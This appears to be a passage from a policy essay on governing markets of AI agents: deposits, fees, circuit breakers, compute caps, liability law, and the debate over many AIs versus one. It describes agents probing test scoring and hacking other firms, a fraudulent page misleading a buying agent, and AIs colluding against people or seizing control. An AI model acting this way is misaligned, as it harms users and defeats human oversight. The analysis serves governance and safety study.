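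All of this assumes that agents serve owners who care about money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mostly to be trying to find out how a test was scored. A fine would have affected them only if OpenAI had changed their training or supervision in response.

### Charges, circuit breakers and limits on computing power

A deposit covers harm to a particular victim. When an agent causes a little harm to everyone, Tomašev and colleagues would charge it directly for that harm, much as a government taxes pollution. In their example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes every later search slower and less accurate. If each duplicate costs 2,000 other users a tenth of a cent, the total harm is $2, so a $2 fee makes it unprofitable to add a duplicate for a benefit of 50 cents. The fee would depend partly on how closely an entry resembles existing ones. The market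 would also have to verify new entries, because false entries that don't resemble existing ones would otherwise be cheap to add.

They also consider a tiny tax on every interaction. At a tenth of a cent per message, a 50-message negotiation would cost 5 cents, while sending a million messages to probe for weaknesses would cost $1,000. They acknowledge that such a tax has downsides, such as penalising agents that ask one another useful questions.

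Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal. Stock exchanges use them because automated trading can go wrong quickly. Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash, in which US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. In an agent market, a sudden rise in transactions might first trigger higher fees or a limit on the fastest agents, and then a pause in all non-essential activity until someone finds the cause. For the energy customers, a compulsory delay before each switch might be enough, since it would give suppliers time to adjust before everyone moved again.

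The market would also limit how much computing power a group of agents could accumulate. If a group began to monopolise computers or create new agents unusually fast, the market could isolate it and impose a strict quota. These limits are meant to prevent a runaway increase in ability as well as an ordinary monopoly. A cap depends heavily on the identity system, because without it a company limited to 10% of the market's computers could control all of them through ten subsidiaries. The cap also would not apply to computers outside the market.

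A cap does not ensure that everyone gets a fair share. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The aim is for nobody to prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents would still bid more skilfully and that people without agents would be left out.

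### The café's purchase with these instruments

Suppose the café buys its oven in such a market. The research and payment agents have each deposited $3,000, and a person has to approve any payment above $15,000. The fraudster's page still gets past the filters.

| Instrument | Effect on the $12,000 purchase |
|---|---|
| Identity | The café knows who owns both agents, but the fake supplier is outside the market |
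| Limits on each agent's role | The research agent cannot pay anyone, but it can still mislead the agent that does |
| Human approval | None, because the payment is below $15,000 |
| Circuit breaker | None, because one oven looks like an ordinary purchase |
| Shared log | Investigators trace the mistake to the page that the research agent read |
| Deposit | The café gets $3,000 if the overseer finds the research agent negligent |
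| Charge for harm to others | None, because the loss falls on the café |
| Limit on computing power | None |

After receiving the $3,000 deposit, the café has still lost $9,000. It can claim that amount from insurance or sue the research company, which it could not easily have done without the identity and the log. If the overseer decides that any agent could have fallen for the page, the café does not get the deposit.

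Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents that work together as a single legal entity, like a company. The café could then claim from both hired agents' deposits and recover $6,000 without proving which one was at fault. The payment company would object that its agent had followed instructions, but it would have a good reason to check suppliers in future. Unlike a company, though, three agents that work together for ten seconds have no directors, and their combined deposits may be the group's only assets.

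The circuit breaker becomes useful if the fraud spreads. Suppose the same page would fool the agents of 300 cafés, for a total loss of $3.6 million. If the market froze payments to the fraudster's account after the twentieth payment, the loss would be $240,000. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before transactions clear, which might do even better. A one-day hold on first payments to an unknown supplier would have given the first café time to notice the fraud, though it would also slightly delay the purchase of an oven from a genuine new supplier.

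### Where the proposal is weakest

A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, because agents in it couldn't buy real goods. Every connection that lets agents order goods, read web pages or send money can also let harm out or an attack in. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They propose defining, monitoring and controlling each connection, and starting with narrow uses. Their paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggests trials such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Trials would provide evidence that nobody has yet, but the results might not carry over to a market in which millions of strangers' agents trade. Owners would also have to choose the controlled market over the open internet, which offers more suppliers and fewer checks. Governments could ban trade with unregistered agents, an option the paper mentions, but the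 ban would be hard to enforce across borders.

People cannot review transactions as fast as AI agents can make them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so a market with a million daily transactions would need more than 10,000 reviewers to check them all. Tomašev and colleagues propose a three-stage system in which AI overseers flag suspicious activity, a second automated stage freezes accounts and gathers evidence, and people handle only the most difficult or important cases. If 1% of transactions reached people, about 104 reviewers would be enough.

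Those reviewers might still approve things too readily. People who see one plausible case after another tend to trust the machine and stop thinking for themselves. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known failures into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch too few, the remedy is to slow the system down or hire more reviewers. That advice is sound, but it conflicts with the speed that makes agents attractive.

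Safer agents also cost more to run. Suppose an extra check costs $2 per job and cuts the chance of a $12,000 loss to the client from 1% to 0.2%. The check saves the client $96 on average, but a client who cannot see the difference will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues would certify safe agents so that those agents can charge more, and would let insurers set higher premiums for risky ones. They admit that risks are difficult to estimate in advance for complex tasks. A deposit could help even if clients cannot tell which agents are safer. If the agent's owner forfeits $3,000 when a loss is detected, and the chance of detection is 50%, the check saves the owner an average of $12 per job, well over its $2 cost. If the chance of detection is only 5%, it saves $1.20, and the owner will skip the check.

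Finally, whoever runs the directory, the log and the circuit breakers can decide who may trade. A government could use them to shut out critics, and a company could use them against competitors. A powerful group of agents might take them over. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and want several independent bodies to oversee the market, but leave open how to keep those bodies honest. They also like the idea of licensed private auditors that compete for business, which could weaken oversight if owners choose the most lenient one.

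Two papers by the same researchers differ on how to identify agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* favours identifiers that owners control without a central authority, while *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for a central directory. In a decentralised system, no single body can exclude an agent, but there is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a dangerous agent has lost its credentials. Reid and colleagues note that current systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which does not suit agents that run for months. Expelling bad agents from a market quickly will probably require some central power, with legal limits on how the market's operator can use it.

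### What exists in 2026

Parts of the infrastructure already work. Agents from different companies can communicate and use tools through the Agent2Agent and Model Context protocols. In January 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, letting some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar systems around the same time. Each payment can be traced to a cardholder, so these systems are the closest thing in everyday use to an identity tied to a legal owner. They identify the customer but not the owners of other agents that helped with the purchase.

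The technical standards for agent identities are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation to issue them. They contrast this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that gave websites a simple way to prove their identity and soon became almost universal. They also found no working reputation system that could withstand both fake identities and agents' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism, and no way to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms.

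The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February, as National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports. NIST asked for comments on agent security and on a non-binding concept paper about identity and authorisation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors.

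US liability law was written for people and companies. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that nobody would be liable. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer in August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still reported essential gaps, especially for model developers.

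Two proposals in Congress would fill some of these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The difference matters most when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen. Under the first proposal, the victim might get nothing, while under the second, the developer would pay and would probably raise its prices to cover the cost.

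A German court ruled in June that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users could check them. The ruling suggests that a company cannot simply blame its AI, but it concerns published statements rather than a purchase that passes through several companies' agents. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. The EU also revised its product liability rules that year to cover software. The revised rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals for injury and for damage to property or data, so they would not help a café that had lost money to fraud.

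Elsewhere, governments have mostly published guidance. Singapore released a model framework for agents in January, and Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued advice on adopting them.

| Area | In use or in force | Proposed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and payment | Shared protocols, payment systems that recognise agents | A common system of deposits |
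| Identity | Technical standards | A trusted issuer, NIST guidance |
| Emergency stops | Controls within one platform | Halts across platforms |
| US law | General liability and hacking law | The Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan draft |
| EU law | AI Act, existing liability law | New product liability rules, from 9 December |
| Singapore and Australia | Guidance on agents | Liability for groups of agents |

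## Are many AI systems safer than one?

Anyone who can expel a dangerous agent from a market can also expel a critic or a competitor. The same problem arises globally. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could do enormous harm if its leaders were malicious or wrong, but without such an authority, one reckless project might cause a disaster.

### The case for many

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann of the Foresight Institute argues that people have neglected the dangers of putting one organisation in charge of advanced AI. That organisation could impose values that much of the world rejects, and nobody could later replace those values. It might also drift from its purpose, as she thinks the boards that review human-subjects research have done.

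If one organisation held all the power that advanced AI brings, control of it would be worth almost any risk, so ruthless people would compete hardest for it. Dividing the power among ten organisations would cut the gain from taking over one of them to a tenth, and the other nine could resist. Spies and attackers would also have only one target if there were a single organisation. Its AI might deceive people more easily, because one organisation would probably test its systems less thoroughly than a whole industry of rivals and users would.

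The Foresight Institute spends $3–5 million a year on grants for the kinds of technology that Duettmann recommends, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But she admits that the two sets of risks are hard to weigh, and claims only that multipolar futures deserve more attention.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) thinks competition between several closed developers is much less risky than a monopoly, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. He would like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own.

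In his earlier essay, Naam put the burden of proof on people who want a single AI. He argued that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. That history is good evidence about dictatorships within countries, but nobody has ever lived under a world government. Having several great powers, none of which could dictate to the rest, also did not prevent the First World War. One reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make anyone safer.

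Sam Altman made the case for many AIs in October, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He argues that human society is robust because many people cooperate and keep one another in check. He had worried that AI would lead towards one centralised mind, but teams of agents now make him more hopeful.

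OpenAI sells agents, so the future Altman prefers would be very good for its business. Parekh points out that the interview appeared in the week Anthropic filed to go public. A bigger problem is that a trillion AIs could all run on one company's models and so have a single controller.

Altman himself described how unequal such a world might be. In Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he compares two companies that compete for the same thing. If one can spend $10,000 on computing and the other $100,000, he says, the result is obvious. A trillion AIs would therefore not be much of a check if a few owners had most of the computers.

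In *All Watched Over* (2026), which he wrote after a discussion with Altman, Boaz Barak compares today's AI to the huge mainframes of the 1960s. Personal computers later spread computing power widely, but AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive. Barak thinks power will probably concentrate by default, and that people will have to design AI to distribute it. He argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

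### The case for one

Bostrom wants a singleton mainly because it could end arms races. With no rival about to overtake it, a singleton could spend as long as it liked on safety. It could enforce limits everywhere and settle disputes without war. In a multipolar world, any of the powerful AIs might attempt a takeover at any time, and each owner might have good reasons to do things that leave everyone worse off.

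Checks and balances also depend on the parties being roughly equal. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical analogies to argue that a large strategic advantage makes formal checks irrelevant, because the weaker party can no longer contest the stronger one's actions. People can check one another partly because nobody can copy himself. Suppose twenty AIs start with equal workforces of copies. If one doubles its workforce every month and the others double theirs every two months, the first will have 77% of the total after a year. A shortage of chips would probably slow this growth, but the others would still have to notice and respond within months.

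Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think a multipolar world is safer, but they recognise that people could become civilian casualties of a long conflict between AIs. This makes the risks hard to compare, because most of the risk from a single AI comes at once, when it turns out to be aligned or not, while the risk of war between many AIs continues for as long as they remain rivals.

A rough calculation shows how low the yearly risk of a multipolar world would have to be for it to be safer than a single AI. Suppose the single AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and that people are safe if it is. People would have the same chance of surviving a century in a multipolar world with a 2.3% yearly risk of destroying humanity. If the single AI had a 90% chance of being aligned, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.1% for the multipolar world to be safer. Progress in alignment therefore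 strengthens the case for one AI, unless it also makes war between many AIs less likely. The calculation ignores the possibility that the single AI faithfully serves a tyrant.

### Could AIs make a deal that leaves people out?

AIs that keep one another in check might not protect people. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AGI would not be benevolent by default and that even a modest standard of alignment is extremely difficult to meet. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with people. To do so, they might examine one another's code to predict which of them would keep a promise. People could not join in, because they could neither check an AI's code that well nor offer their own minds for inspection.

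Duettmann proposes a more hopeful use of the same technique. She cites work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read one another's code, which lets them cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. In her version, each person has an AI that looks for good deals and negotiates on their behalf. Code that AIs can inspect would make both outcomes easier, and which one people get depends on whether the AIs doing the bargaining represent them.

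Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs could trust one another enough to bargain. If they are right, people have less reason to fear a deal between AIs and more reason to fear a war.

People might still have some influence as allies. A commenter on Duettmann's essay suggested that people who could not defeat either of two warring superintelligences might decide which one won. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly compare humanity to a small state in an international coalition. Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the world's military and industrial capacity, and people control 10%. Any two of the three can outmatch the third, so people are as useful an ally as either AI. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, people don't have this influence, because the strongest AI can outmatch the other two combined.

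Even with the more favourable shares, the two AIs could take the people's 10% and divide it equally, leaving each with half of everything without a war. To prevent this, people need at least one AI that would refuse the deal. It might refuse because it is aligned, or because it still needs people for something, though such a need becomes less likely as machines take over more work. People would also have to choose the right ally. If each AI accused the other of planning to betray them, people might be unable to tell which was lying.

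### Twenty AIs with a 10% chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their preference for many AIs over one with a thought experiment in which every new AI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have this minority of reliable advocates than a 10% chance of complete success.

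Whether the minority is large enough depends on how many advocates people need. The table gives the chance of getting at least that many from twenty AIs, if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. The 10% column uses their figure, and the 50% and 90% columns assume developers are better at alignment.

| Aligned AIs needed | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 90% chance |
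|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 20 | 32% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 of 20 | 13% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 of 20 | 4% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0007% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| All 20 | Almost 0% | 0.0001% | 12% |
| A single AI on its own | 10% | 50% | 90% |

When each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, twenty AIs are better than one if people need up to four aligned AIs as advocates, and worse if they need five or more. One advocate might be enough if its main job is to warn people while they can still act, but people might need ten if the AIs settle their differences by force. When each AI is more likely than not to be aligned, having many looks much better, provided that the aligned ones can restrain the rest.

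If a single misaligned AI could kill everyone, all twenty would have to be aligned. Even if each has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all twenty are is only 12%, so a single AI would be far safer. This row is more relevant to a threat such as an engineered disease, where defence is slow and one attacker may be enough.

Counting AIs also assumes that they are equally powerful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligned systems may be slightly less capable because of their extra constraints, an effect known as the "alignment tax". Two aligned AIs out of twenty could then have less than a tenth of the power. Another difficulty is that developers mostly train commercial AI to serve its users and owners. If twenty AIs each faithfully served a different rival company, there might be none that represented the interests of humanity as a whole.

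### What happens if they share a training method

The figures for twenty AIs depend heavily on the assumption that each succeeds or fails independently. If developers train them all the same way and the method has a hidden flaw, all twenty may be misaligned. The next table keeps the 10% chance for each AI but adds a probability that all twenty succeed or fail together. Otherwise, their outcomes are independent.

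| Probability of a shared fate | At least 1 aligned | At least 5 aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 4% |
| 50% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If twenty AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, they are no safer than one. Sharing an alignment method can still help, because it raises the chance of getting at least five aligned AIs, even though it lowers the chance of getting at least one. Someone who thinks one advocate is enough should therefore want developers to try different methods, while someone who thinks people need many advocates might want every developer to use the best method known. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise part of this trade-off, warning that a more varied population of AIs may be harder to align with a single strategy, though it is also harder for one attacker to defeat.

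In 2026, three companies lead the field. If each company's models are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the three companies' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company's models are aligned is 27%, however many copies each company runs. Even that may be too high, because researchers move between companies, read the same papers and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Large models from different developers make many of the same mistakes on test questions, but this is only indirect evidence about alignment, since two models could share gaps in their knowledge without sharing harmful goals.

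The same doubt applies to plans for AIs to supervise one another. *Rapid fire governance* proposes that AGIs from several organisations audit each other, so that oversight fails only if they all fail at once. This works only if the AGIs have different weaknesses. Debates in which AIs try to expose each other's errors should also be more trustworthy if the AIs have unrelated designs, because they are less likely to collude. Huxiu reports that Altman sees promise in having models with competing incentives watch each other. He added that people will eventually need to be highly confident that the models themselves are aligned.

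### Many systems under one limit

A common authority could set a few limits and leave everything else to competing owners. Altman moved towards this position during 2026. In August, he warned that people frightened of losing control might give up a lot of liberty for safety (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). SiliconANGLE took this as a criticism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and noted that OpenAI keeps its own best models closed. By December, Altman wanted governments to limit how far AI could get ahead of people. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that his confidence that nothing will go wrong after full recursive self-improvement is "not super-high".

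*Keep The Future Human* proposes forbidding systems that are autonomous, general and superhuman all at once. Developers could still build narrow systems, general systems at human level, and powerful "oracles" that only answer questions. Systems that combine two of the three features would need much more careful management.

This would leave plenty of room for specialised AI, but patchwork AGI could get around it, because a network of individually legal systems might be autonomous, general and superhuman as a whole. To close this gap, the authority would have to monitor how systems connect as well as what each can do. It may therefore need broad powers to inspect much of the economy, even though its purpose is narrow.

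It also matters who holds those powers. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, favours a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have fewer conflicts of interest than a company, but someone would still need the power to enforce its decisions.

Several governments could hold that power jointly. Suppose ten governments can order a data centre to shut down, but only if seven agree. If each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse the power, the chance that at least seven do is about 1 in 110,000. If each has an 80% chance of supporting a justified shutdown, at least seven will do so 88% of the time. Requiring nine votes would make abuse even less likely, but a justified shutdown would then succeed only 38% of the time. Allied governments tend to vote together,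 so the real risk of abuse would be higher than calculated here.

### Would a temporary authority give up its power?

Central control might be needed only until defences have caught up. Scott Alexander wants to keep a private version of this as an option, which he calls plan C. Companies that take alignment seriously would race to get as far ahead as they can, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. During the pause they would work on making one AI safe, and they would release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

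Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is functionally the same as an openly nationalist plan to dominate the world with AI. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate so that they will be ahead when it matters. He asks whether the world would be better if everyone acted on the same principle. If every developer that trusted itself followed plan C, they would all race.

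The plan also needs a long lead, because the pause can last only until competitors catch up. That may take a few weeks for the nearest rival and a few months for the best open-weight developers. A company that wanted a longer pause would have to hold its competitors back, perhaps with a government's help, which would bring it much closer to being a central authority.

It is doubtful that any such authority would step down. Barak compares the idea to bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes, and thinks centralised methods may never produce a decentralised future. Early Roman dictators are a more encouraging example, since they took power for an emergency and normally gave it up within six months. But centuries later, Sulla and Caesar held the office without that limit, and each had an army loyal to him personally.

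An authority with advanced AI might not need anyone's loyalty. *Liberty by Design* points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and that companies, governments and armies fail if enough people walk out. Automation removes both checks. The leader of an automated army could stay in power past the end of a fixed term like the one Roman dictators had to respect.

The authority's founders could make its power expire unless outsiders renewed it. For example, AI chips could require a licence that several governments must renew every six months. This would help only if the authority could not make its own chips or break the licensing system. The authority would also face constant pressure to extend its term, because people disagree about when the transition is over. If it changed leaders every four years, and each leader had a 5% chance of refusing to leave, the chance that at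 least one of the first ten refused would be about 40%.

Stepping down could be dangerous too. If the authority had kept people safe only by suppressing its rivals, the old race could restart as soon as it left. Before stepping down, the authority would need to build defences and agreements that worked without it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some people in this debate could change sides if they learned more. Naam says he would reconsider his support for plural AI if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Yudkowsky does believe this, so much of their disagreement is about facts. Other factual disputes concern whether AIs could bargain with one another, how often alignment methods would fail together, and whether a temporary authority would step down.

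Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *v* be the value of surviving under permanent central control. Suppose people have an 80% chance of surviving with many AIs and a 90% chance with one. The single AI is better only if 0.9*v* is more than 0.8, which means *v* is above about 0.89. Someone who puts *v* at 0.95 should choose one AI, and someone who puts it at 0.7 should choose many. If the chance of surviving with many AIs were 45% instead, *v* would only have to be above 0.5, and both people should choose one AI.

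Naam, citing the AI researcher Sebastien Krier, says that people from totalitarian backgrounds often fear the concentration of AI much more than its spread. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, Altman has argued that societies should not accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". *The God Test*, by contrast, argues that advanced technology makes some supranational power necessary, but that a person in a tightly coordinated world might have no more freedom than a cell in a body.

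Barak cites two American cases, the McCarthy period and the National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. The threats from Soviet spies and terrorists were real, but he thinks people later realised that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. Those threats could not have killed everyone, so a person could agree with him about both cases and still accept more control over AI. Someone who considers permanent tyranny worse than extinction would reject that control, because *v* is then negative and central control is the worse choice whatever the odds.
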